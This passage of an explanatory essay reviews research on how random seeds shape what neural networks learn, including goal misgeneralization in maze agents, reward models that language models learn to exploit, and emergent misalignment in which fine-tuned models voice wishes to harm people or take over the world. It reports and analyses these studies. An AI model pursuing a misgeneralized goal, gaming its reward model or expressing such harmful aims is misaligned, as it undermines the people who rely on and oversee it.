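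Much of this variation came from differences in the networks' design. Of the 66 pure counters, 61 had only one layer, and no one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Networks with two layers tended to learn the nesting rule, while those with three varied widely. The seed could change which rule a network learned only when the design allowed more than one. LSTMs, an older type of network, tended to learn the nesting rule regardless of the seed.

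Some networks followed a third rule that did not fit the training data. Eighteen of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, which would have misclassified half of the invalid training examples. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to override it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. A seed can therefore leave a network with a habit that cannot be detected from its final training scores. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned to count.

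The networks also differed internally, even on familiar strings. Li and colleagues could usually predict which rule a network would follow on new strings from the parts of a string it gave most weight to, much as brain activity helped to predict a fly's odor preference. But the internal pattern did not always cause the behavior. Disabling the most common kind of component that tracked nesting made networks follow the nesting rule more.

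### Starting weights or data order?

Li and colleagues used separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, so they could change one without changing the other. The two had similar effects. In many cases, changing either one alone moved a network's score on the new strings by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest changes exceeded 90 points.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) used the same approach to study the addition of long numbers, with three sets of starting weights and five data orders. Some networks could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but results varied greatly with the seed. The researchers attributed this variation to both the starting weights and the data order, and suggested that some starting weights happen to make success more likely.

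Other comparisons conflict. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reviews two studies in which starting weights affected a network's predictions more than data order did, and one in which data order had the larger effect. In a fourth study, which may reconcile these findings, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen changed a single bit in the starting weights, the smallest possible change. The resulting networks' predictions differed as much as those of networks with entirely different seeds. Jordan replicated the result, although it depended on how long training lasted.

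If a tiny change is enough to produce the full effect, we can't divide the differences between networks into a share due to starting weights and a share due to data order, because removing either source would leave the differences almost as large.

The timing of the change matters too. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, and slightly altered the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, with no other source of randomness. At the end they blended the two sets of weights. If the blend had a higher error than the copies, the copies had ended up in different valleys.

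Altering a single weight early in training reliably separated the copies. This sensitivity faded quickly, and the same change made later did not separate them. Networks that had completed pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, could withstand changes orders of magnitude larger. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

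Two networks in different valleys can still behave the same way, because many arrangements of weights produce the same outputs. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compared the networks' internal activity, but they did not test which rules the networks followed on unfamiliar inputs. The BERT runs are better evidence about those rules, and they also show that networks can behave differently even when they share a pretrained starting point.

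### Where runs agree

Training runs that differ only in random seed often get slightly different test scores, but this doesn't necessarily mean that some seeds produce better networks. Jordan tested whether they do by training a network 60,000 times to recognize objects in small photographs. The average accuracy was 94.4 percent, but some seeds exceeded 95 percent.

The lucky seeds' advantage did not carry over to new photographs. Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points.

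Most of the variation came from independent errors on difficult images. For example, 36 percent of the networks recognized one image and 61 percent recognized another. If the two successes were independent, 22 percent of the networks should have recognized both, and 22 percent did. Some networks had more of these chance successes than others.

Jordan could therefore estimate the real differences between networks by subtracting the variation due to chance:

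real variance ≈ observed variance − variance expected from independent errors

The standard deviation of the test scores was 0.149 percentage points, and independent errors alone would produce 0.145. Subtracting the variances implies that the real differences between networks had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. In the sense used for attitude questionnaires, the reliability of a test score as a measure of differences between seeds was only about 0.05, which means that almost all of the variance in scores was measurement error.

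Although the networks were equally accurate, they disagreed about many individual images, mostly ones that were hard to classify. The share of networks that chose a label roughly matched how often that label was correct. For example, among images that about a third of the networks labeled as cats, about a third were cats.

Jordan also found two exceptions. One was unstable training, such as fine-tuning the larger version of BERT. The real standard deviation was about 2.1 points for that version, compared with 0.2 for the smaller one. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version, so general instability is unlikely to explain their results.

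The other exception was a change in the kind of input. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects, which is more than seven times as large but still small. Unfamiliar inputs alone therefore don't make the seed important. The seed had a much larger effect in the BERT test because a shortcut and the correct rule gave opposite answers on the test sentences.

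Networks can also differ consistently on familiar inputs in ways that accuracy does not measure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits and used a program that tries to prove that no tiny change to an image would alter a network's answer. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points, partly because the researchers stopped each training run once it reached 99.4 percent. But for one size of change, the program proved that the answer would not change for 54 percent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across networks.

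This difference carried over to other images, unlike the lucky scores in Jordan's experiment. When Le and Cao split the digits into two sets, the networks' results on the two sets had a correlation of at least 0.96. In Jordan's experiment, the correlation for accuracy was about 0.03. For networks that identified frost in pictures of Mars, though, Le and Cao's correlation was as low as 0.31. Their figures are rough because they used only ten networks and 100 images per task. The program also had only five minutes per image, so a failure to certify an image doesn't prove that a small change would make the network misclassify it.

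The most striking case of agreement is among image generators. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) explains that a diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually covers training images with noise. It can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Randomness therefore enters both in training and in the noise from which each image starts.

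*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared models trained separately on the same images. The models produced nearly identical images when given the same starting noise and a generation procedure that added no further randomness. This was true even when their architectures and training procedures differed.

One likely reason is that this task largely determines the best answer. For any noisy image, the best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. That average depends on the data, not the seed. In the bracket task, by contrast, the training data don't determine the answer for strings on which the two rules disagree.

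### Language models trained from scratch

Training a large language model is so expensive that researchers rarely repeat it to study the effect of the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated runs. It covers small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same collection of English documents. Including the original Pythia models, it has ten seeds for each size, or 50 runs in all. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the documents.

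Training was largely stable. Models of the same size had similar scores on most tests, and their abilities developed at similar stages. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model had sudden jumps in error during training.

But models with similar scores again gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Agreement between seeds ended at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models with a kappa of 0.5 would give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time.

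Models trained from different seeds also seemed to differ in gender bias, but the researchers attribute this mainly to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences.

Agreement did not rise steadily during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds of each size to trace how it changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, so the researchers could compare two models' probabilities directly. If one model assigns the probability p and the other assigns q, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

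divergence = sum over all possible words of p × log₂(p / q)

The divergence is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities. If one model gives "tea" and "coffee" equal chances and the other gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.74 bits.

The models started by treating all words as about equally likely, then became much more alike as they learned which words were common. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 of roughly 143,000, they began to use context and quickly became less alike, even though all of them were still improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models did not and finished training about as different from one another as they had been at the beginning.

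Agreement also depended on the word. The models converged on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but less on nouns and verbs. On rare words they ended up further apart than they had started. We should expect this if seeds matter more where the data constrain the model less.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, put the size of these differences in perspective:

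| Comparison | Typical divergence (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| Different seeds, 410 million weights | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia model | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Randomly chosen models of any type | 2.2 |

A byte is roughly one letter of English text. By this measure, changing the seed alters a language model less than changing its size or training it further. But the figure for seeds leaves out the two outlier runs, and it is an average over ordinary text. Two models could have a low average divergence and still respond very differently to an unusual request. The models are also tiny by 2026 standards, and the encouraging trend toward agreement in larger models comes from a narrow range of sizes.

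### When the seed matters

A seed can make a large difference only if the training data leave at least two solutions open without strongly favoring one. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) deliberately changed this balance in the data they used to train small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gives the right question, because they are the same word. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary works, because moving the first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

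All the training questions fit both rules. But the models were also trained to copy statements, and the researchers varied the grammar of those statements. When no statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", none of the models from the 50 seeds learned the main-verb rule. When every statement had one, the models strongly favored that rule.

The seed affected the outcome when the researchers mixed the two kinds of statement. With some mixtures, the runs that stabilized scored near either 100 or 0 percent on the new questions, while others kept switching between the rules throughout training. All of them still scored perfectly on familiar questions. The copying task contained no examples of how to form a question, but its sentences largely determined which rule the models used and whether the seed could change it.

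Seeds also matter when a network has barely enough capacity or data to learn something. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks always failed. At many larger sizes, the results had two peaks, one for runs that succeeded and one for runs that did badly. Success became more common as the networks grew.

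An average hides this pattern. Suppose successful runs score 80 percent and failed runs score 5 percent. If the share of successes rises from 40 to 60 percent, the average rises gradually from 35 to 50 percent, but the most common result jumps from 5 to 80 percent. Zhao and colleagues argue that some apparently sudden leaps in the abilities of larger models happen this way. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a leap even though only the odds of success have changed.

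They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. To avoid training whole models repeatedly, they gave the last layers new random weights and retrained the models on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10 percent of the data, the runs of a model with 500 million weights split into two groups. One scored near zero because it didn't give answers in the required form, and the other did at least as well as guessing. The split disappeared when questions made up more than 20 percent of the data. It also disappeared at 10 percent in a model three times as large.

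More data and larger models therefore made these runs agree, but the task had a clear right answer that appeared in training. No number of extra examples of properly nested brackets would settle whether a string like `)(` is valid.

Sometimes a training method produces the same result from most seeds but not all. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues trained pretrained image models to judge whether two squiggles were the same. They trained their best design from five seeds. Four of the resulting networks could judge new kinds of objects almost perfectly, and the fifth did substantially worse. A researcher who had trained only one or two networks could easily have missed the exception. Such exceptions are difficult to rule out for the largest language models, because few people can afford to train one more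 than once.

### Comparing networks with individual people

Cognitive scientists are also interested in seeds as a way to study how people differ from one another. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) noted that researchers had made little effort to model individual differences with neural networks. It proposed training several copies of a network with different starting weights, or with different amounts or orders of experience, and then testing them like human subjects.

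*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* (2025) carried out a version of this proposal. The researchers recorded the accuracy, confidence and response times of 60 people identifying digits. They then trained 60 copies of each of three types of network on the same task, one copy per person, with different starting weights.

The networks differed substantially from one another, and some resembled particular people. A network that resembled someone on one measure, such as confidence, tended to resemble that person on the others too. The researchers could use these matches to better predict how individuals would respond.

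With 60 networks and 60 people, some close matches would occur by chance, but chance alone would not make them consistent across measures or useful for prediction. A simpler possible explanation is that the networks and people vary mainly in how good they are at the task, since people who find a task easy tend to be accurate, confident and fast all at once.

The 60 people also had different genes and a lifetime of different experiences, so the match does not show that people differ because their brains started out with different random connections either. Random starting weights can produce variation that resembles the combined effect of all these causes, but we can't infer from this how much each one contributes.

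*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) compared people with 63 networks as groups, rather than matching individuals. Both learned to classify items, most of which followed a rule and some of which were exceptions. They received feedback after every item and had the same number of trials. When the items came in no special order, both groups learned the rule before the exceptions. The typical network passed 60 percent accuracy on rule-following items after 48 trials and on exceptions after 144, though five networks never reached that level on the exceptions.

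The researchers also found strong similarities between the two groups in the range of strategies they used. This is evidence that networks can reproduce some of the variety in human learning, at least on a short laboratory task. But every item had a correct answer, and feedback pushed all the learners toward it. Differences in how quickly people learn a classification may have little to do with why two people who understand the same religion or political program disagree about whether to support it.

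## Agents and language models trained on the same reward from different random seeds

An agent that learns from reward can face the same ambiguity as a network that learns to classify brackets. The imaginary warehouse robot, for example, would earn the same points whether it headed for the delivery pad or the lamp above it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

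Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to dodge the obstacles and reach it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

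An agent like this still gets many coins, because they happen to lie on its route. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the small advantage could come just from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three maze games:

| Training | Test | What the agent pursued |
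|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | The corner |
| Yellow line anywhere | Yellow gem and red line | Usually the gem |
| Reward for opening chests, with few keys and many chests | Many keys and few chests | All the keys, including useless ones |

In the second game, the agent had to choose between an object of the right color and one of the right shape. It chose color in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

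Even a single agent may not have a single goal. These agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. In CoinRun, the critic predicted the most reward just before the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times that it reached the wall, instead of stopping where the critic predicted the most reward.

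Langosco and colleagues describe the behavior as "consistent across multiple random seeds". The reward, the levels and the network's design together seemed to lead every run to the same wrong goal. The reward function alone did not determine that goal, since the intended goal would have earned just as much. A later study of the choice between color and shape suggests that the agreement between runs depended partly on which objects the researchers used in the test.

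### More than 1,000 agents in a small maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed that the program for the original maze shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from agents not seeing the line.

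The researchers built a smaller maze with no dead ends, in which both objects were always visible and had pure colors. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a yellow line and nothing for anything else. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. Each seed set the starting weights and the mazes the agent trained in.

Every agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes, each with two objects. The researchers measured preference as the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first, and capability as the average number of steps it took. Trained agents took about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers treated 80 percent as a full preference. With 1,000 mazes, chance should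 shift an agent's preference score by only about 1.6 percentage points. Large differences between these agents are therefore real, unlike most of the accuracy differences Jordan found among image classifiers.

When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. The same agents differed more when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one. Many now went for the line and others for the gem, and most reached their object as efficiently as before.

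The likely explanation is how computers store color. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward each way. On a black background, a green line does not appear in the red channel, so an agent that relies on that channel will go to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both objects and may pick the one shaped like a line.

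Red and green lines gave different results at first, probably because the maze's background textures contained unequal amounts of the two colors. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two colors were much more similar. About as many of these agents preferred a red line as a green one, although many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both color channels.

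If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They usually did, but the first preference explained only 56 percent of the variance in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as color.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel, and expected them to behave alike. When the agents were given a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each. The researchers do not know why. The yellow line also appears in the green channel, where these agents had never seen a goal, so training may have done little to correct their response to it. The starting weights could then have determined whether it attracted or repelled them.

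To look for rarer behavior, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when the lines were pure red, green or blue. Two seemed to ignore the blue channel.

The researchers searched many measurements for oddities, so it is not surprising that some agents were unique in some respect. But an agent's choices in 1,000 mazes can't be due to chance in the test. How common the behavior is remains much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

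### Is a preference for a color channel a value?

An agent that uses only the red channel cannot see the green line, so going to the gem does not show that it prefers the gem. Similarly, a colorblind person who brings home the wrong sweater hasn't shown a different taste in sweaters. Many of these agents may have learned the same goal, roughly "reach the bright line", and differ only in how they detect it. That would be a difference in perception more than in values, though it would still matter to anyone who used the agents, since two with perfect training records would go to different places.

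A stricter test is whether an agent's choices fit together. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with particular colors and shapes. Some had one goal, and others had one goal followed by a second. The researchers then offered each agent all 276 pairs that could be made from 24 objects, 100 times per pair. If an agent has stable preferences, each object should have a single score, s, that predicts all of its choices:

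probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require such consistency, because these agents had only seen one object at a time.

The agents also remained attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agent came to value that feature more and the new goal's other feature less. Brown and Young therefore call the agents' values "path dependent". Reversing the order of the goals sometimes changed the final preferences significantly, but across all the agents the order explained only a small part of the variation.

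Brown and Young used only one seed for each training history, so they could not measure the effect of the seed directly. But their mathematical model predicted preferences fairly well from the training history alone, which would have been impossible if preferences had varied randomly with the seed. They also found that shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze with a similar network, so neither preference seems to be a general rule.

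If we judge by consistent choices, a maze agent can have something like a value, meaning a ranking that guides what it does in new situations. The color-channel agents may have such rankings too, but much of their disagreement probably comes from what they can detect.

### How training by reward can amplify chance

Langosco and colleagues point out that when an agent learns by acting, every change in its behavior also changes the situations it learns from next.

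A simple model shows how much chance can matter. An agent can walk to a lamp or a bell and earns one point for either. Before each trip, it chooses by drawing a token from a bag that starts with one lamp token and one bell token. After each reward, it puts the token back and adds another of the same kind. The first choice is equally likely to be the lamp or the bell, but on any later trip the agent is twice as likely to repeat that choice as to switch. An agent that happens to visit the lamp on its first three trips will, on average, go there on 80 percent of all later trips.

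Across seeds, every long-run share of lamp visits from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. About 40 percent of the agents will therefore end up visiting one object more than 80 percent of the time, although the reward function rewards both equally. Similarly, the arm in which a fly started the shock experiment influenced many of its later choices.

If the bell instead earns slightly more than the lamp and the agent adds slightly more tokens for it, the bell will win in every run, though it may take a long time. Self-generated experience makes the seed important mainly when the reward does not distinguish between the options.

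Two studies of language models fit this prediction. *MLToolBench* (2026) ran reinforcement learning three times from the same 35-billion-weight model, changing only the order of the tasks and the random choices the model made while attempting them. Because the starting weights were identical, this isolates the effect of a model's own experience better than the maze studies do. After 100 updates, the three models succeeded on 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent of familiar tasks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, also with three seeds for each setting. The larger models solved about 62 percent of the problems, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points, and the mix of failure types was also similar across seeds. In both studies, training rewarded answers that worked, so early differences were unlikely to last.

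Training a language model on its own text can also amplify chance differences. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this kind of training by giving a model a trait and then repeatedly training it on what it wrote. Repetition usually added little, but in some cases a trait such as hopelessness grew from round to round. The researchers repeated two of these cases with ten new seeds in each of two setups, one of which also involved retraining the starting model. With a new seed, that model often failed to acquire enough of the trait for later rounds to amplify.

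### Reward models that differ only in seed

The maze agents all had exactly the same reward function. Developers of language models often cannot write one, because no line of code can recognize a helpful answer. They instead train a second network, called a reward model, on pairs of answers that people have compared. It gives each answer a score, r, and learns to make the scores fit the comparisons:

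probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. This means that a seed can change the reward function itself.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ when only the random seed changes. They pretrained a language model from scratch with five seeds, then used five more seeds to turn each copy into five reward models, making 25 for each task and size. The largest had 3 billion weights. The 25 models were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data. When judging summaries of online posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

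The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 16 new answers. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, even though they had different seeds in the later stage that taught them what people prefer. So chance in pretraining, the first and more general stage, affected the models' choices more than chance in the later stage.

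Using a reward model to train a language model increased the disagreement between reward models. The language model learns to give answers that its own reward model overrates, and these answers become increasingly unlike the ones people compared. Reward models with other seeds, especially other pretraining seeds, gave such answers much lower scores. Combining five reward models, for example by taking their median score, reduced the problem, and combining models from different pretraining seeds worked best.

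Combining the reward models did not eliminate the problem, because they shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to be helpful, the models overused formulaic answers, and when they trained them to summarize well, the summaries became too long. All of the reward models gave these outputs high scores. Presumably these habits came from the comparisons used to train the reward models or from the way the networks learn, so changing the seed could not remove them.

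### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes included a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training used examples instead of a reward, but the examples also left some behavior unspecified, such as how the model should answer someone who is bored.

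Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared each model with a copy that had trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the extra misalignment caused by insecure code in the five models that showed a statistically significant effect with at least one seed:

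| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count the first two models as consistently misaligned and the other three as inconsistent, which overstates how much the seed mattered. The Llama model's score of 0.99 with the first seed means that the test could not rule out chance, which does not show that the model stayed aligned. In all five models, the effect pointed the same way with both seeds and differed mainly in size. Seed 200 always had the larger effect. By chance, one seed or the other would have the larger effect in all five models about one time in 16, but seed 200 might also have put the examples in a more harmful order.

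The seed also affected when misalignment began. Training lasted about 40 steps, and the last safe step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other. Models typically learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases. However, a stopping point chosen by testing a single run could still be wrong for the next run.

Smaller studies report similar variation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained on insecure code with three different seeds gave misaligned answers 4.25, 1.75 and 2.75 percent of the time, compared with zero before training. These figures show that training had an effect but not that the seeds differed, because the plausible range for the first seed, 0.25 to 11.75 percent, includes the rates for the other two.

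*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used five seeds for each combination of model and training data, and measured how readily the models complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful regardless of the seed, but the seed affected how harmful the model became. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion weights had a harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed.

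Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using five different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They hoped that some schedule would teach the model to give the bad advice without making it broadly misaligned, but none did. The apparent differences between equally well-trained runs shrank steadily as the researchers tested more answers, so the differences were probably mostly measurement error. The researchers varied the schedule and not the seed, but their result suggests that training can easily reach the broadly misaligned solution in several ways.

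The model's earlier training may explain part of this agreement. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how badly it would answer different questions afterward. They also related emergent misalignment to what Betley and colleagues call weird generalization, in which a narrow habit in the training examples spreads to the model's general behavior.

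In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often models displayed a trained persona in the domain where they had learned it and in other domains. Plotted against each other on scales stretched near 0 and 100 percent, the two rates fell close to a straight line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, and models from the Qwen and Llama families followed nearly the same one. Training only some of the layers changed the slope. For unsafe behavior, training only the later layers let a model learn the behavior well in the training domain while showing less of it in other domains.

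If runs with different seeds follow the same line, many of them differ in how strongly they learned a persona rather than in which one they learned. This would fit Schreiber and Goldstein's results, but testing it properly would require many seeds at a single setting.

### Political opinions after repeated training

The closest thing to a twin study of attitudes in language models comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers. Three models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, trained on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers. The researchers then scored each model:

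agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

A score of 1 means the model always sided with Democrats when it sided with either party, and 0.5 means it favored neither.

Liu and colleagues ran the whole procedure with three seeds for each model and for five sequences of training methods. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 and averaged about 0.04. At a standard deviation of 0.04, two runs would differ by about 0.045 on average, or 4 or 5 answers in 100. Changing the mixture of training data had a far larger effect, moving one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99.

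The models also exaggerated the majority view. If 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic, for example, the model usually sided with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time. This happened with all three seeds.

One of the methods was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers and learns from the differences in their rewards. When GRPO directly followed training on example answers, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.064 in two of the three models, two to three times as large as without GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness comes from the sampled answers, since different seeds lead a model to try different answers and receive different rewards. The bag of tokens illustrates this kind of amplification. But the third model varied less with GRPO than without it, and three seeds are too few to establish whether GRPO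 increases the variation.

The small spread between seeds was measured only on reworded versions of training questions, while the seed should matter most on questions that training left open. The models showed the same leanings more weakly on new questions, but the researchers did not measure how much this varied by seed.

The answers also reflected the models' opinions less than they appeared to. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, a model's apparent politics usually reversed too. The options often ran along a scale, such as from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the models had partly learned which option numbers to choose. We would not say a person had firm views on taxes if those views flipped when a survey listed the answers in reverse order. The result therefore shows that stated answers are stable across seeds, but it does not show that underlying values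 are stable.

### What two or three seeds can miss

Most of these experiments on fine-tuned language models used two or three seeds per setting, and none used more than five except the hopelessness cases, which had ten repeats. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, explains that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

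Researchers can't estimate the spread well from only three runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one they calculate. Rare behavior is even easier to miss. If one run in five learned a different goal, a sample of three runs would include no such run about half of the time. If one in 512 did, as in the maze with the white line, the sample would include none more than 99 percent of the time.

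The narrow ranges in language models are therefore reasonable evidence about the typical run but almost none about outliers. Most of the runs also started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the pretraining seed mattered more than the seed for later training, so repeating only the final stage probably understates how much results can vary by chance.

### Training situations that separate the goals

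The simplest way to make agents agree is to show them situations where the competing goals lead to different rewards. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization by placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere.

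Making two percent of levels reveal which goal an agent has learned is not always enough to teach it the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of these levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, it had to be elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels for ordinary training to reliably produce agents that sought the cheese. When the false goal was a dish that usually lay under the cheese, about 1 percent of revealing levels was enough.

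An agent with the wrong goal loses very little reward if the levels that reveal the mistake are rare. Suppose the agent is meant to reach the cheese, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of levels, and the most an agent can earn in any level is one point. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops improving an agent once it is within 0.01 points of the best possible average score, it may never correct the mistake.

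Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore changed how the training program chooses levels. They used regret, which measures how much better the agent could have done:

regret = best possible reward in a level − the agent's reward

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is somewhere else. A program that replays high-regret levels therefore makes the rare levels with the cheese away from the corner more common in training, without changing the reward function. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1 percent of levels, every version of this method produced agents that sought the cheese, while ordinary training did not.

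The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the game with keys and chests, one version estimated it from the highest reward the agent had earned in a level. The agent seldom did well when chests were scarce, so the program underestimated the agent's regret in exactly the levels needed for training, and the most flexible version did worse than ordinary training. The program also can't return to levels it has never encountered, although some versions can create such levels by editing others.

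The main results are averages across seeds with standard errors, which do not directly show how many agents learned each goal. But if agents solve nearly every solvable level on average, few of them can be pursuing a different goal. The agreement between agents extends only to goals that the training levels distinguish. Moving the cheese around a maze teaches an agent not to head for the corner, but if the cheese is always yellow, training does not determine whether the agent will prefer a yellow gem or red cheese.

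## Whether a pair of twins and a pair of training runs can be compared

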